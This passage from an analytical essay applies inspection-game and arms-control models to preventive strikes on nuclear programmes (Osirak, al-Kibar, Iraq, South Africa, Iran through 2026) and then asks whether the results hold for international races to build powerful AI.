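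One thorough visit can detect violations as quickly, on average, as several lighter ones, with less work. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store with 100 seals on its casks of spent fuel, which inspectors can visit at three points in the year. To keep the expected delay in detecting a violation at six months, inspectors can check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two, or 46 on each of three. The single visit requires the fewest checks in total and the least travel.

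### When the penalty is an attack

In a standard inspection game, the penalty falls on the violator and the inspector imposes it automatically. A preventive attack, however, costs the rival 4 in the near/far example, so the rival attacks only if it believes the accusation. If deterrence worked so well that nobody built the weapon, the rival would have no reason to believe an accusation, as with the spies' reports in the 2017 model by Jelnov and colleagues. With β at 0.6 and f at 0.1, an accusation justifies an attack only if at least one developer in ten is building the weapon. Announcing a policy in advance may not solve this, since a government may well reconsider before starting a war over an accusation that is probably false.

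The penalty can also disappear if detection comes too late. A fare-dodger caught at the end of the journey still has to pay the fine, but a developer exposed after it has finished its weapon may face no attack. In Avenhaus's timing model, a false alarm imposes a fixed loss on both sides, who then carry on as before. If a false alarm leads to preventive war, nobody can correct the mistake before the attack.

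An inspection can also reveal military secrets that would help a rival attack, such as the location of the developer's air defences. It must then be much more accurate to protect the developer. Suppose that an inspection reveals enough to reduce the rival's loss from an attack from 4 to 2. The rival's attack threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. At p = 0.5, a clean report then prevents an attack only if β is at least 3/4, instead of 1/3.

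### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a theory of arms control on this problem. They argue that a state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, so this fear, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, is not enough to explain it. They therefore ask why states don't let inspectors in.

In the model, a developer and its rival divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. The developer can pay k to seek a new weapon. The attempt succeeds in that period with probability λ, and the rival detects it with probability τ. Admitting inspectors raises τ but may also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict. The rival offers the developer a larger share of the benefit for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it catches the developer cheating. A deal must satisfy two conditions.

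The first is *transparency*. If δ is the weight that a state gives to next period's payoffs, the developer must not gain by cheating in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

W is what the developer could get from a conflict once it has the weapon, V is what it gets if the rival catches it cheating, and S is the value a deal saves compared with that punishment. The left-hand side is the reward the developer risks losing, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

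The second condition is *security*. The rival must not gain by exploiting what its inspectors have learned. If A is what it could get from a conflict while the developer is open, and U is what the developer gets if it closes its doors and its attempt to arm then fails, the condition is

1 + δA + δ[λW + (1 − λ)U] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace. The left-hand side adds the benefit in the current period to the most each party could get by breaking the deal. The rival would break it by attacking an open developer, and the developer by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefit satisfies both parties.

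As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so that peace is worth 10. A conflict now would give the rival 6.5 and the developer 3, so a deal saves 0.5. An armed developer would get 8. Let λ be 0.1 and k be 0.15. The two sides then fight if they can't make a deal. The temptation to cheat is 0.09 × 5 − 0.15 = 0.30, and a detection probability of 63 per cent would deter cheating if inspection gave nothing away. The security condition requires A to be no more than about 6.67, so inspections can raise the rival's payoff from a conflict by at most 0.17 above 6.5.

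Now suppose the rival's spies detect 30 per cent of attempts without help, and every extra 10 percentage points of detection also makes the expected outcome of a conflict better for the rival and worse for the developer by the same amount.

| Shift per 10 points of detection | Detection needed for transparency | Highest detection that is secure | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | Yes |
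| 0.02 | 64% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.04 | 66% | 72% | Barely |
| 0.05 | 67% | 63% | No |

In the last row, inspections thorough enough to reassure the rival would also tempt it to attack. Coe and Vaynman prove that without such a shift, some deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. If monitoring were perfect, a developer that cheated would be no better off than without a deal, so the rival would risk nothing by making one. They show in their online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

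### The evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings. In one, the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1990, they argue that inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have endangered Saddam Hussein himself.

The second is the period between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of one in time. No such agreement covered armies or air forces. Conscripts could expand an army quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so spies were not enough to check limits on them. Allied supervisors had checked German forces after 1918, which suggested that inspections could work. But Britain did not want inspectors to discover how little it had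 in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

This comparison is useful because the same governments, in the same years, accepted limits on one kind of weapon and rejected them on others. It doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the model is about an enemy that might attack, and British ministers worried partly about France, a friendly state that might lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it. Monitoring also worked less well than the governments believed. Germany secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s, and after leaving the naval treaties, Japan hid the size of its largest battleships' guns from American intelligence for years.

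The third setting is the Cold War. In 1951 a CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but reveal more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the first strategic arms limitation agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The Soviet Union also had more long-range missile launchers than the United States by 1972, which probably made a limit easier for it to accept.

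They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these rivalries, not how much spending better inspections would have prevented. The documents show that governments often considered the trade-off. It is harder to tell whether it decided the outcome, since an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always object that inspectors are spies.

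### Ways of giving less away

The best-documented remedy is to limit what inspectors can measure. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably count them. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in the most secret American factories either.

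The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 replaced this proposal with a narrower arrangement that let American inspectors permanently watch the exits of one Soviet missile plant, at Votkinsk. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor there that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. This eases the trade-off because inspectors learn almost as much about compliance but much less about anything else. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but detection only had to be good enough to make cheating unattractive.

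Besides the sensor, Soviet leaders' view of inspection had also changed. They had come to believe that their generals opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so they expected it to do less harm. But leaders who want a treaty for other reasons may also find it easier to believe that inspections are harmless, and we cannot separate the two explanations using this case.

*Managed access* lets the inspected state control what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive displays, switch off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. It must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions in some other way. Managed access relaxes the trade-off if the secrets and the banned activity are in different places. If they are in the same room, a cover hides both and lowers β.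 At p = 0.5, a cover that reduced β from 0.8 to 0.3 would leave the rival too suspicious to spare every developer with a clean report. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little practical evidence about how well the procedure would work in a dispute.

A neutral inspector could enter everywhere and report only whether the state is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off between accuracy and secrecy, but the developer has to trust the inspector to keep its secrets, and the rival has to trust it to report a violation. American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq, and a state aware of these reports will treat a neutral team as a possible source of intelligence for its enemy.

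States can also choose to limit something that is easier to check. Because reactors and enrichment plants are harder to hide than a workshop, a ban on producing bomb material needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on assembling the weapon. This eases the trade-off as long as the developer has no hidden stock of material. Sometimes, though, the easier limit creates a different burden. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easy to verify by banning civilian motor vehicles too, but this would have harmed their economies.

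Better satellites and sensors reduce the need for inspectors, but they also show an attacker where to aim. States also cannot count on these tools to keep improving faster than concealment. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that commercial AI and manufacturing tools could steadily make a nuclear programme easier to hide, while detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. Their simulations assume that detectors start with an advantage, and they present the model as a way to compare scenarios, not as a forecast.

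## What does the nuclear record show?

The nuclear record is the obvious place to test these models, because states have bombed several nuclear programmes and inspectors have worked in most of the targeted countries. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that had passed inspection, which contradicts the simplest model, in which a developer that admits inspectors and passes is safe from a fearful rival.

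### Osirak, 1981

Iraq said that Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, was for peaceful science. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking the reactor's fuel. Inspectors last visited in January 1981 and accounted for all the fuel. By then France, which supplied the reactor, had delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly half of what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

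Israel's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons, and had suspected this before there was any evidence from the finished building. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Israel approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites as early as 1977. Iran bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, but did little damage. Fuhrmann also writes that Iraq was not on the verge of building a weapon when Israel attacked.

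Israel attacked Iraq's reactor on 7 June 1981, years before Iraq could have had a bomb and earlier than the rival in Bas and Coe's model would have attacked. Israel acted then because it expected the reactor to start within months, and bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

This can reverse the rival's decision. In the near/far example, suppose the rival sees a 0.5 chance that the reactor will lead to a bomb. If it could wait until it knew the truth and still attack for a loss of 4, it would lose 2 on average by waiting. If it could no longer attack once the reactor was running, it would lose 5 on average by waiting, so it would attack at once.

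A clean inspection did not help Iraq much, because Israel feared what Iraq would do later. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and inspectors who find all the fuel in place today cannot guarantee that it will be there in two years. The Osirak raid therefore fits the commitment problem better than any model in which the rival is unsure only about the developer's progress. Israel also had an election on 30 June, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin doubted that his opponent would order the raid.

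The Osirak raid may have led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that it did, and that Iraq had previously been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm programme. None of the models allows for this, because in them an attack can only end or delay a programme, not make the developer want the weapon more.

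### Syria, 2007

Syria never declared the reactor it was building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors did not find the reactor because they did not know where to look. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the site on 6 September, before the reactor began operating.

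Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the Syrian site, but President George W. Bush refused. American intelligence officials later said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Fuhrmann quotes the memoir in which Bush calls the bombing militarily straightforward but expects "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. The two governments had much the same evidence but made opposite decisions. A Syrian bomb would have been a greater danger to Israel than to the United States, so Israel had a lower threshold for attacking.

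The agency took much longer to reach a conclusion. Syria bulldozed the ruins, said the building had been a non-nuclear military site, and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found uranium particles, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. In May 2011 the agency reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

Debs and Monteiro's model of secret investment fits the Syrian case best, but it assumes a single investment, and Syria still lacked at least one essential plant. As at Osirak, the reactor's approaching start-up explains the early date of the attack better than closeness to a bomb does.

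### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while a secret weapons programme went on in buildings that Iraq had not declared. Western intelligence also missed much of the programme. On the eve of the war, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In April 1991 it denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons, without keeping adequate records.

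After Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and former weapons chief, defected in 1995, Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. It admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and that in August 1990 it had begun a plan to seize the inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb with it. The agency's inspectors had checked that fuel in November 1990 and correctly found it in place, but their check did not reveal what Iraq intended to do with it.

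By 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb, though questions remained about its chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the strikes' targets mattered to the nuclear programme.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying it had no banned weapons. By March 2003 the United Nations inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had made 731 inspections at 411 sites. The IAEA had separately reported 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were probably not for centrifuges,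 and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The other team found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. Its head, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. On 16 March 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that Saddam Hussein had reconstituted nuclear weapons. The invasion began four days later.

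The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in its main 2004 report that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found no concerted effort to restart the programme, and only a small number of old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he valued Iran's uncertainty about what he had. These conclusions about his intentions rely heavily on interviews with Saddam and captured officials, and the group found no written plan for rebuilding the weapons.

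The risk that inspectors miss weapons explains part of the outcome. If the rival puts the chance of hidden weapons at 0.9, and inspectors would find them four times in five, a clean report lowers that chance only to 0.64, still well above the threshold of 0.4. A second, independent clean report would lower it to 0.26. On these numbers, Blix's request for more time was worth granting, unless the inspectors would have kept missing the same hiding places.

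Iraq in 2003 fits the tragic outcome in the 2017 model less well than Jelnov and colleagues suggest. In that outcome, the developer refuses inspection and the rival's spies correctly report that there is no bomb. In 2003, inspectors were inside Iraq, and American intelligence wrongly reported that it had weapons. The case is closer to an ordinary false alarm combined with an inspection whose results the rival did not trust.

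Iraq also resembles the silent developers in Dye's argument, who have nothing to show. Its claim in 2003 that it had no banned weapons was broadly true, but it had destroyed them without witnesses and could not prove how many. Inspectors could confirm that a building was empty, but not that production figures from 1991 matched what Iraq had buried in the desert.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi records to explain why Iraq did not do more to prove its innocence. A state that has stopped cheating must decide how much to admit, since confession may end its punishment or bring more. Iraq's disclosures in 1995 made inspectors more suspicious by showing how much it had hidden. It was also doubtful whether honesty would end the sanctions. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the UN should lift them if Iraq complied with its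 weapons obligations.

She also finds that the regime could not fully control its own officials. Even after the leadership had ordered them to cooperate, some kept documents or gave evasive answers because they feared punishment for saying too much. The models leave this out because they represent the developer as one player that knows its own type and chooses one signal.

Her account competes with the strategic-ambiguity reading, in which Saddam kept others guessing to deter Iran. The Survey Group's interviews partly support that reading, but Iraq's repeated public denials count against it, since a state that wants its neighbours to think it is armed is unlikely to keep denying it. Both motives may have operated, and fear of confessing is enough to explain most of the behaviour that outsiders took for concealment.

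### South Africa, 1993

In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. South Africa assured President Jimmy Carter that it did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them. Nobody could check this because South Africa's enrichment facility, the Y Plant, was closed to inspectors. The assurance about the country's intentions was false.

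Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union considered a preventive strike in the 1970s and asked the United States to help attack South Africa's Y Plant, but Washington did not respond positively. Western governments instead pressed South Africa to abandon a planned nuclear test. It abandoned the test but kept building bombs, completing six during the following decade.

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of South Africa's nuclear bombs in early 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and opened its nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not mention the bombs. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six and dismantled them all, and invited the agency to go wherever it needed. By September the agency had found no sign that any bomb components remained.

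South Africa was able to prove it had no weapons left because it could show where the material had gone. Inspectors compared years of daily operating records from the Y Plant with the uranium in storage. They could also question the people who had built the bombs. Iraq could offer much less because it had destroyed its evidence along with its weapons.

South Africa's 1993 disclosure is not evidence of whether inspections prevent attacks, because nobody was preparing to attack the country at the time. Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the white government was about to lose power. The government had little need for the weapons and good reason not to leave them to its successor.

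The earlier secrecy fits the models no better. South Africa planned to keep other countries uncertain about its arsenal and, if it was in serious danger, to reveal it privately to Western governments so that they would intervene. None of the models includes an outside government that might step in to protect a state.

### Iran from 2015 to the war of June 2025

Iran has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful. Under the agreement of July 2015, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also allowed much closer monitoring than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The American government said that under the agreement Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

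The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Donald Trump still withdrew in May 2018, partly because many of the limits would expire. Inspectors could confirm that Iran was complying that year, but not what it would do after the limits expired, so the commitment problem arose here too.

Iran began to exceed the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent then grew as inspectors lost access. Going from 60 per cent to the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb is a short technical step.

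| Date | Stock at 60 per cent | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | None | Close monitoring under the 2015 agreement |
| February 2021 | None | Iran ends the additional monitoring |
| May 2022 | 43 kg | Iran removes 27 cameras the following month |
| October 2023 | 128 kg | Iran has barred several experienced inspectors |
| February 2025 | 275 kg | Inspectors still check declared enrichment sites |
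| May 2025 | 409 kg | Unchanged |
| 13 June 2025 | 441 kg (estimate) | Israel attacks and inspections stop |

By the agency's yardstick, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran therefore added enough for about three bombs between February and May 2025. Its total stock of enriched uranium on 13 June was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60 per cent and 184.1 kg at 20 per cent, according to agency figures reported by Radio Farda (2025).

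These figures establish how much material Iran had but not whether it was making a weapon, and governments disagreed about that. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies said that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. When Israel attacked, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said after the first strikes that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

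The attack came soon after a dispute over inspections. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors were to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but inspectors could not check his claim. The fighting ended on 24 June.

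The timing of Israel's attack fits Bas and Coe's prediction that a rival waits until the developer is close to a bomb. Much of the evidence that Iran was close came from inspectors, who were still measuring its uranium stock a few weeks before the war. Proof of progress may therefore have made the attack more likely, as in the models where a rival attacks a developer it knows is close but not one whose progress is unknown. The inspectors' loss of other access may also have made an attack more likely, since Israel could be less sure of noticing secret final work on a bomb. Because the stock grew while access shrank, nobody can say how much each contributed.

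Attacking Iran had also become less dangerous for Israel. Israeli air strikes in October 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences, and Israel's war in Lebanon had weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally there. A rival that expects to lose less by attacking has a lower attack threshold, so it may attack even if its view of the developer has not changed.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspections in Iran stopped completely after the American and Israeli attacks, Grossi said in a September 2025 IAEA statement announcing an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to his statement to the agency's board that month. They had not returned to the bombed ones. In Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador blamed the attacks for the situation.

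Early in 2026 the agency called inspections "indispensable and urgent" and said that successful talks between the United States and Iran would help, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). A second war began on 28 February, and strikes again hit nuclear sites. Shafaq News reported on 4 June that, after three months of war, the agency's assessment of the programme had hardly changed. Iran had still not accounted for the 440.9 kg.

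Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026), published later that month, reported that Grossi expected inspectors to return. By November they had visited only the Bushehr power station, from 12 to 15 September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this the only visit since June 2025, but Grossi's statement of November 2025 contradicts that. In September, the board had referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

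Limited fighting continued. JNS reports an American strike on a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November and Iranian drones aimed at Bahrain. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, American officials told NBC News that the two countries had been exchanging mostly unannounced strikes for two months, with Iran responding almost daily.

On 18 November Grossi said the agency could not tell where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi: We do not know where Iran's nuclear material is* (2026). The figure of 440.9 kg is an estimate for the day the first war began, and nobody outside Iran has published a verified figure since. The agency has not found that Iran diverted any of the material, but it cannot rule this out. It has also never seen the new plant at Isfahan. Weiss reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a tunnel complex there,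 and that satellites have photographed vehicles moving nearby.

The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the near/far example they would be right to read the refusal as a sign of guilt, but Iran's situation differs because an inspection might help an attacker.

Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked. Associated Press adds that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran also said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks.

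This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A government hiding 440 kg of usable uranium would refuse inspectors in these conditions, but so might one whose uranium is buried under rubble, because inspections would show its enemy what to bomb next. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in peacetime. A government with something to hide would also have reason to complain about espionage, so the complaint doesn't establish whether uranium is being hidden.

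The second war also shows a limit of the models in which one attack ends the danger. Bombing can destroy a known plant, but containers of uranium are small enough to move, so a rival may not be able to find the material and cannot reliably destroy it if it doesn't. After the first attack, the rival knew less about the remaining programme than before.

### Who attacks whom

The best-known statistical study is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010). They collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. A state counted as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorised a strike that never happened, it asked another country for help, or its senior ministers argued privately for an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps used regression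 analysis to test which conditions made such cases more likely.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme when the two had fought each other before, when the developer was highly autocratic, or when their foreign-policy interests diverged. The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the coding of the cases, which depends on judgements about what leaders said in private.

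None of the three conditions concerns how far the developer had got or what inspectors could see. They help explain why Israel bombed Iraq and Syria but not Algeria, although Fuhrmann notes that Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons too. Israel had not fought a major war with Algeria. In terms of the near/far example, hostility increases the rival's loss if the developer finishes a weapon, which lowers the rival's threshold for attacking.

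A state's progress also seems to affect its risk of attack. A summary of research by Sobek, Foster and Robison for the Rising Powers Initiative reports that the risk rises as a state gets closer to nuclear weapons and drops sharply once it has them. This agrees with Bas and Coe's finding about estimated time to completion. However, the research covers militarised conflict in general, including disputes over territory, not just strikes on nuclear sites.

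Fuhrmann and Kreps also find that neither likely retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters attackers. The individual cases make this doubtful. In his later survey, Fuhrmann attributes American restraint towards China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly to the likely military consequences, and India's restraint towards Pakistan in the 1980s partly to fear of condemnation. Leaders may cite such concerns to justify a decision made on other grounds. But Fuhrmann and Kreps count these near-attacks as serious consideration in their statistics, so their result may reflect what makes leaders consider attacking more than what stops them.

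### Why the record cannot settle the question

There have been few attacks, and many happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, but only a handful outside an ongoing war. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. If a few decisions like that one had gone the other way, any comparison between developers close to a weapon and developers far from one would have changed.

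States also choose whether to admit inspectors, so comparing those that do with those that don't can make inspection look more protective than it is. In the near/far example with p = 0.5, the 50 far developers out of 100 open their facilities and are not attacked, while the 50 near ones refuse and are attacked. Inspecting the 50 that refused would not save any of them, because the rival would still learn that they were near, yet a comparison of the two groups would suggest that inspection prevents every attack.

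It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that inspections lead to war, because the most intrusive ones take place where suspicion is already high, as in Iraq after 1991. In North Korea, inspectors' discovery of irregularities helped start the crisis of 1994, in which the American government was prepared to risk war before it reached a deal. Without inspectors there might have been no crisis that year, but the nuclear programme would still have existed.

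It is also hard to establish what rivals believed. Leaders usually explain an attack after deciding on it, when they have reason to make the danger sound imminent. Intelligence estimates are better evidence, but governments release them selectively, and over Syria, two governments with similar estimates acted differently. Cases in which the threat of attack stopped a programme before it began may leave no trace, though in Debs and Monteiro's model these are the cases where detection works best.

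A country's nuclear progress was rarely the only motive for attacking it. In 1998 the United States made the removal of Saddam's government its official policy, so even perfect proof that he had no weapons might not have prevented the 2003 invasion. American cruise missiles had struck the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant near Baghdad in January 1993, but Fuhrmann describes the strike as punishment for Iraq's failure to comply fully with inspections.

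## Do these results hold for a race in artificial intelligence?

Work on races in artificial intelligence (AI) relies more on models and arguments than on past cases. The models use the same tools as models of nuclear programmes, but they mostly deal with other questions, such as whether racing states will neglect safety or how long a pause could last. None of them includes a rival that attacks because inspectors have found that a developer is close to succeeding.

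### Safety in a race

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as powerful AI or a biological weapon. The paper mentions that a state might attack a rival to stop its progress, but the danger in its model is an accident that harms both sides.

Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. A state that leads by g in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−dg)), where d is the *decisiveness* of the race. At d = 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η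 is the *enmity* between them. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings, in which capabilities are unknown even to the states themselves, private (each state knows only its own) or public. The table applies their formulas to the extreme case in which even the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory, with enmity set to 0.9 and every capability in the range equally likely.

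| Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if unknown | If private | If public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities become public, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, but states that turn out to be close neglect safety to win. In this example, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more in capability takes no risk, but one that is ahead by 0.1 accepts an 89 per cent chance of disaster. If capabilities are private, a state's safety depends on its own capability. Any state above 1.9 takes no risk, so two equally strong states above that level are dangerous only if they know that they are equal.

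In less decisive races, luck matters more and a state gains less by neglecting safety. States that know they are evenly matched then take much more care, so openness becomes the safer setting. In the illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the safer setting changes at d = 6.

Inspections that showed two states how close they were in the race could therefore calm a fearful rival and still make an accident more likely. There is little historical evidence for this. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the public launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to hurry an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. This example shows a state speeding up when it learns that its rival is slightly ahead, but it does not show that the hurry caused a disaster.

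*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the effect of monitoring would change during a race. In its model, the first state to deploy a powerful AI system pays I, and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. The other state gains nothing. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D, whichever of them deployed it. D therefore does not affect the choice between going first and going second, and a state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

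With invented values of 0.5 for π, 1 for I and 10 for D, each state would rather deploy first than let the other do so once V exceeds 2. But deployment brings an expected gain only if V exceeds 12. If V is between 2 and 12, a state deploys at an expected loss because it thinks the other will deploy if it doesn't. With proof that the other state was years away from deploying, it could wait.

Near the end of the race, the same monitoring would show a lagging state that its rival was about to succeed. Tan expects the lagging state to respond by rushing out an unsafe system first, but argues this informally and does not prove it. The model also leaves out the lagging state's other option, attacking its rival.

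### Proving restraint

Preventive attack is central to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Here the developer's type is its intentions, which are either *restrained* or *aggressive* and known only to the developer.

The game has three steps:

1. The developer sends a signal. For example, it can accept a penalty that it will suffer if it later exploits its AI against the rival.
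2. The rival attacks or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the developer obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose, as in the near/far example, that the rival loses 4 by attacking and 10 if the developer exploits its advantage. The developer also loses 4 in an attack. An aggressive developer gains 10 by exploiting its advantage, before any penalty, and a restrained one gains nothing. Both sides get 0 if there is neither an attack nor exploitation.

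If the penalty is at least 10, there is a pooling equilibrium in which both types accept the penalty and the rival waits. The rival still does not know which type it faces, but the penalty stops both from exploiting their advantage. In general, the penalty must be at least as large as the aggressive developer's gain.

In a separating equilibrium, the restrained developer would accept the penalty and the aggressive one would refuse it. The rival would then attack any developer that refused, so the aggressive one would lose 4. If it accepted instead, it would avoid the attack and get at least 0, since it could leave its advantage unused. It would therefore copy the restrained developer. Patell and Guest prove that a penalty of any size would fail to prevent this, because both types prefer any outcome without an attack to being attacked.

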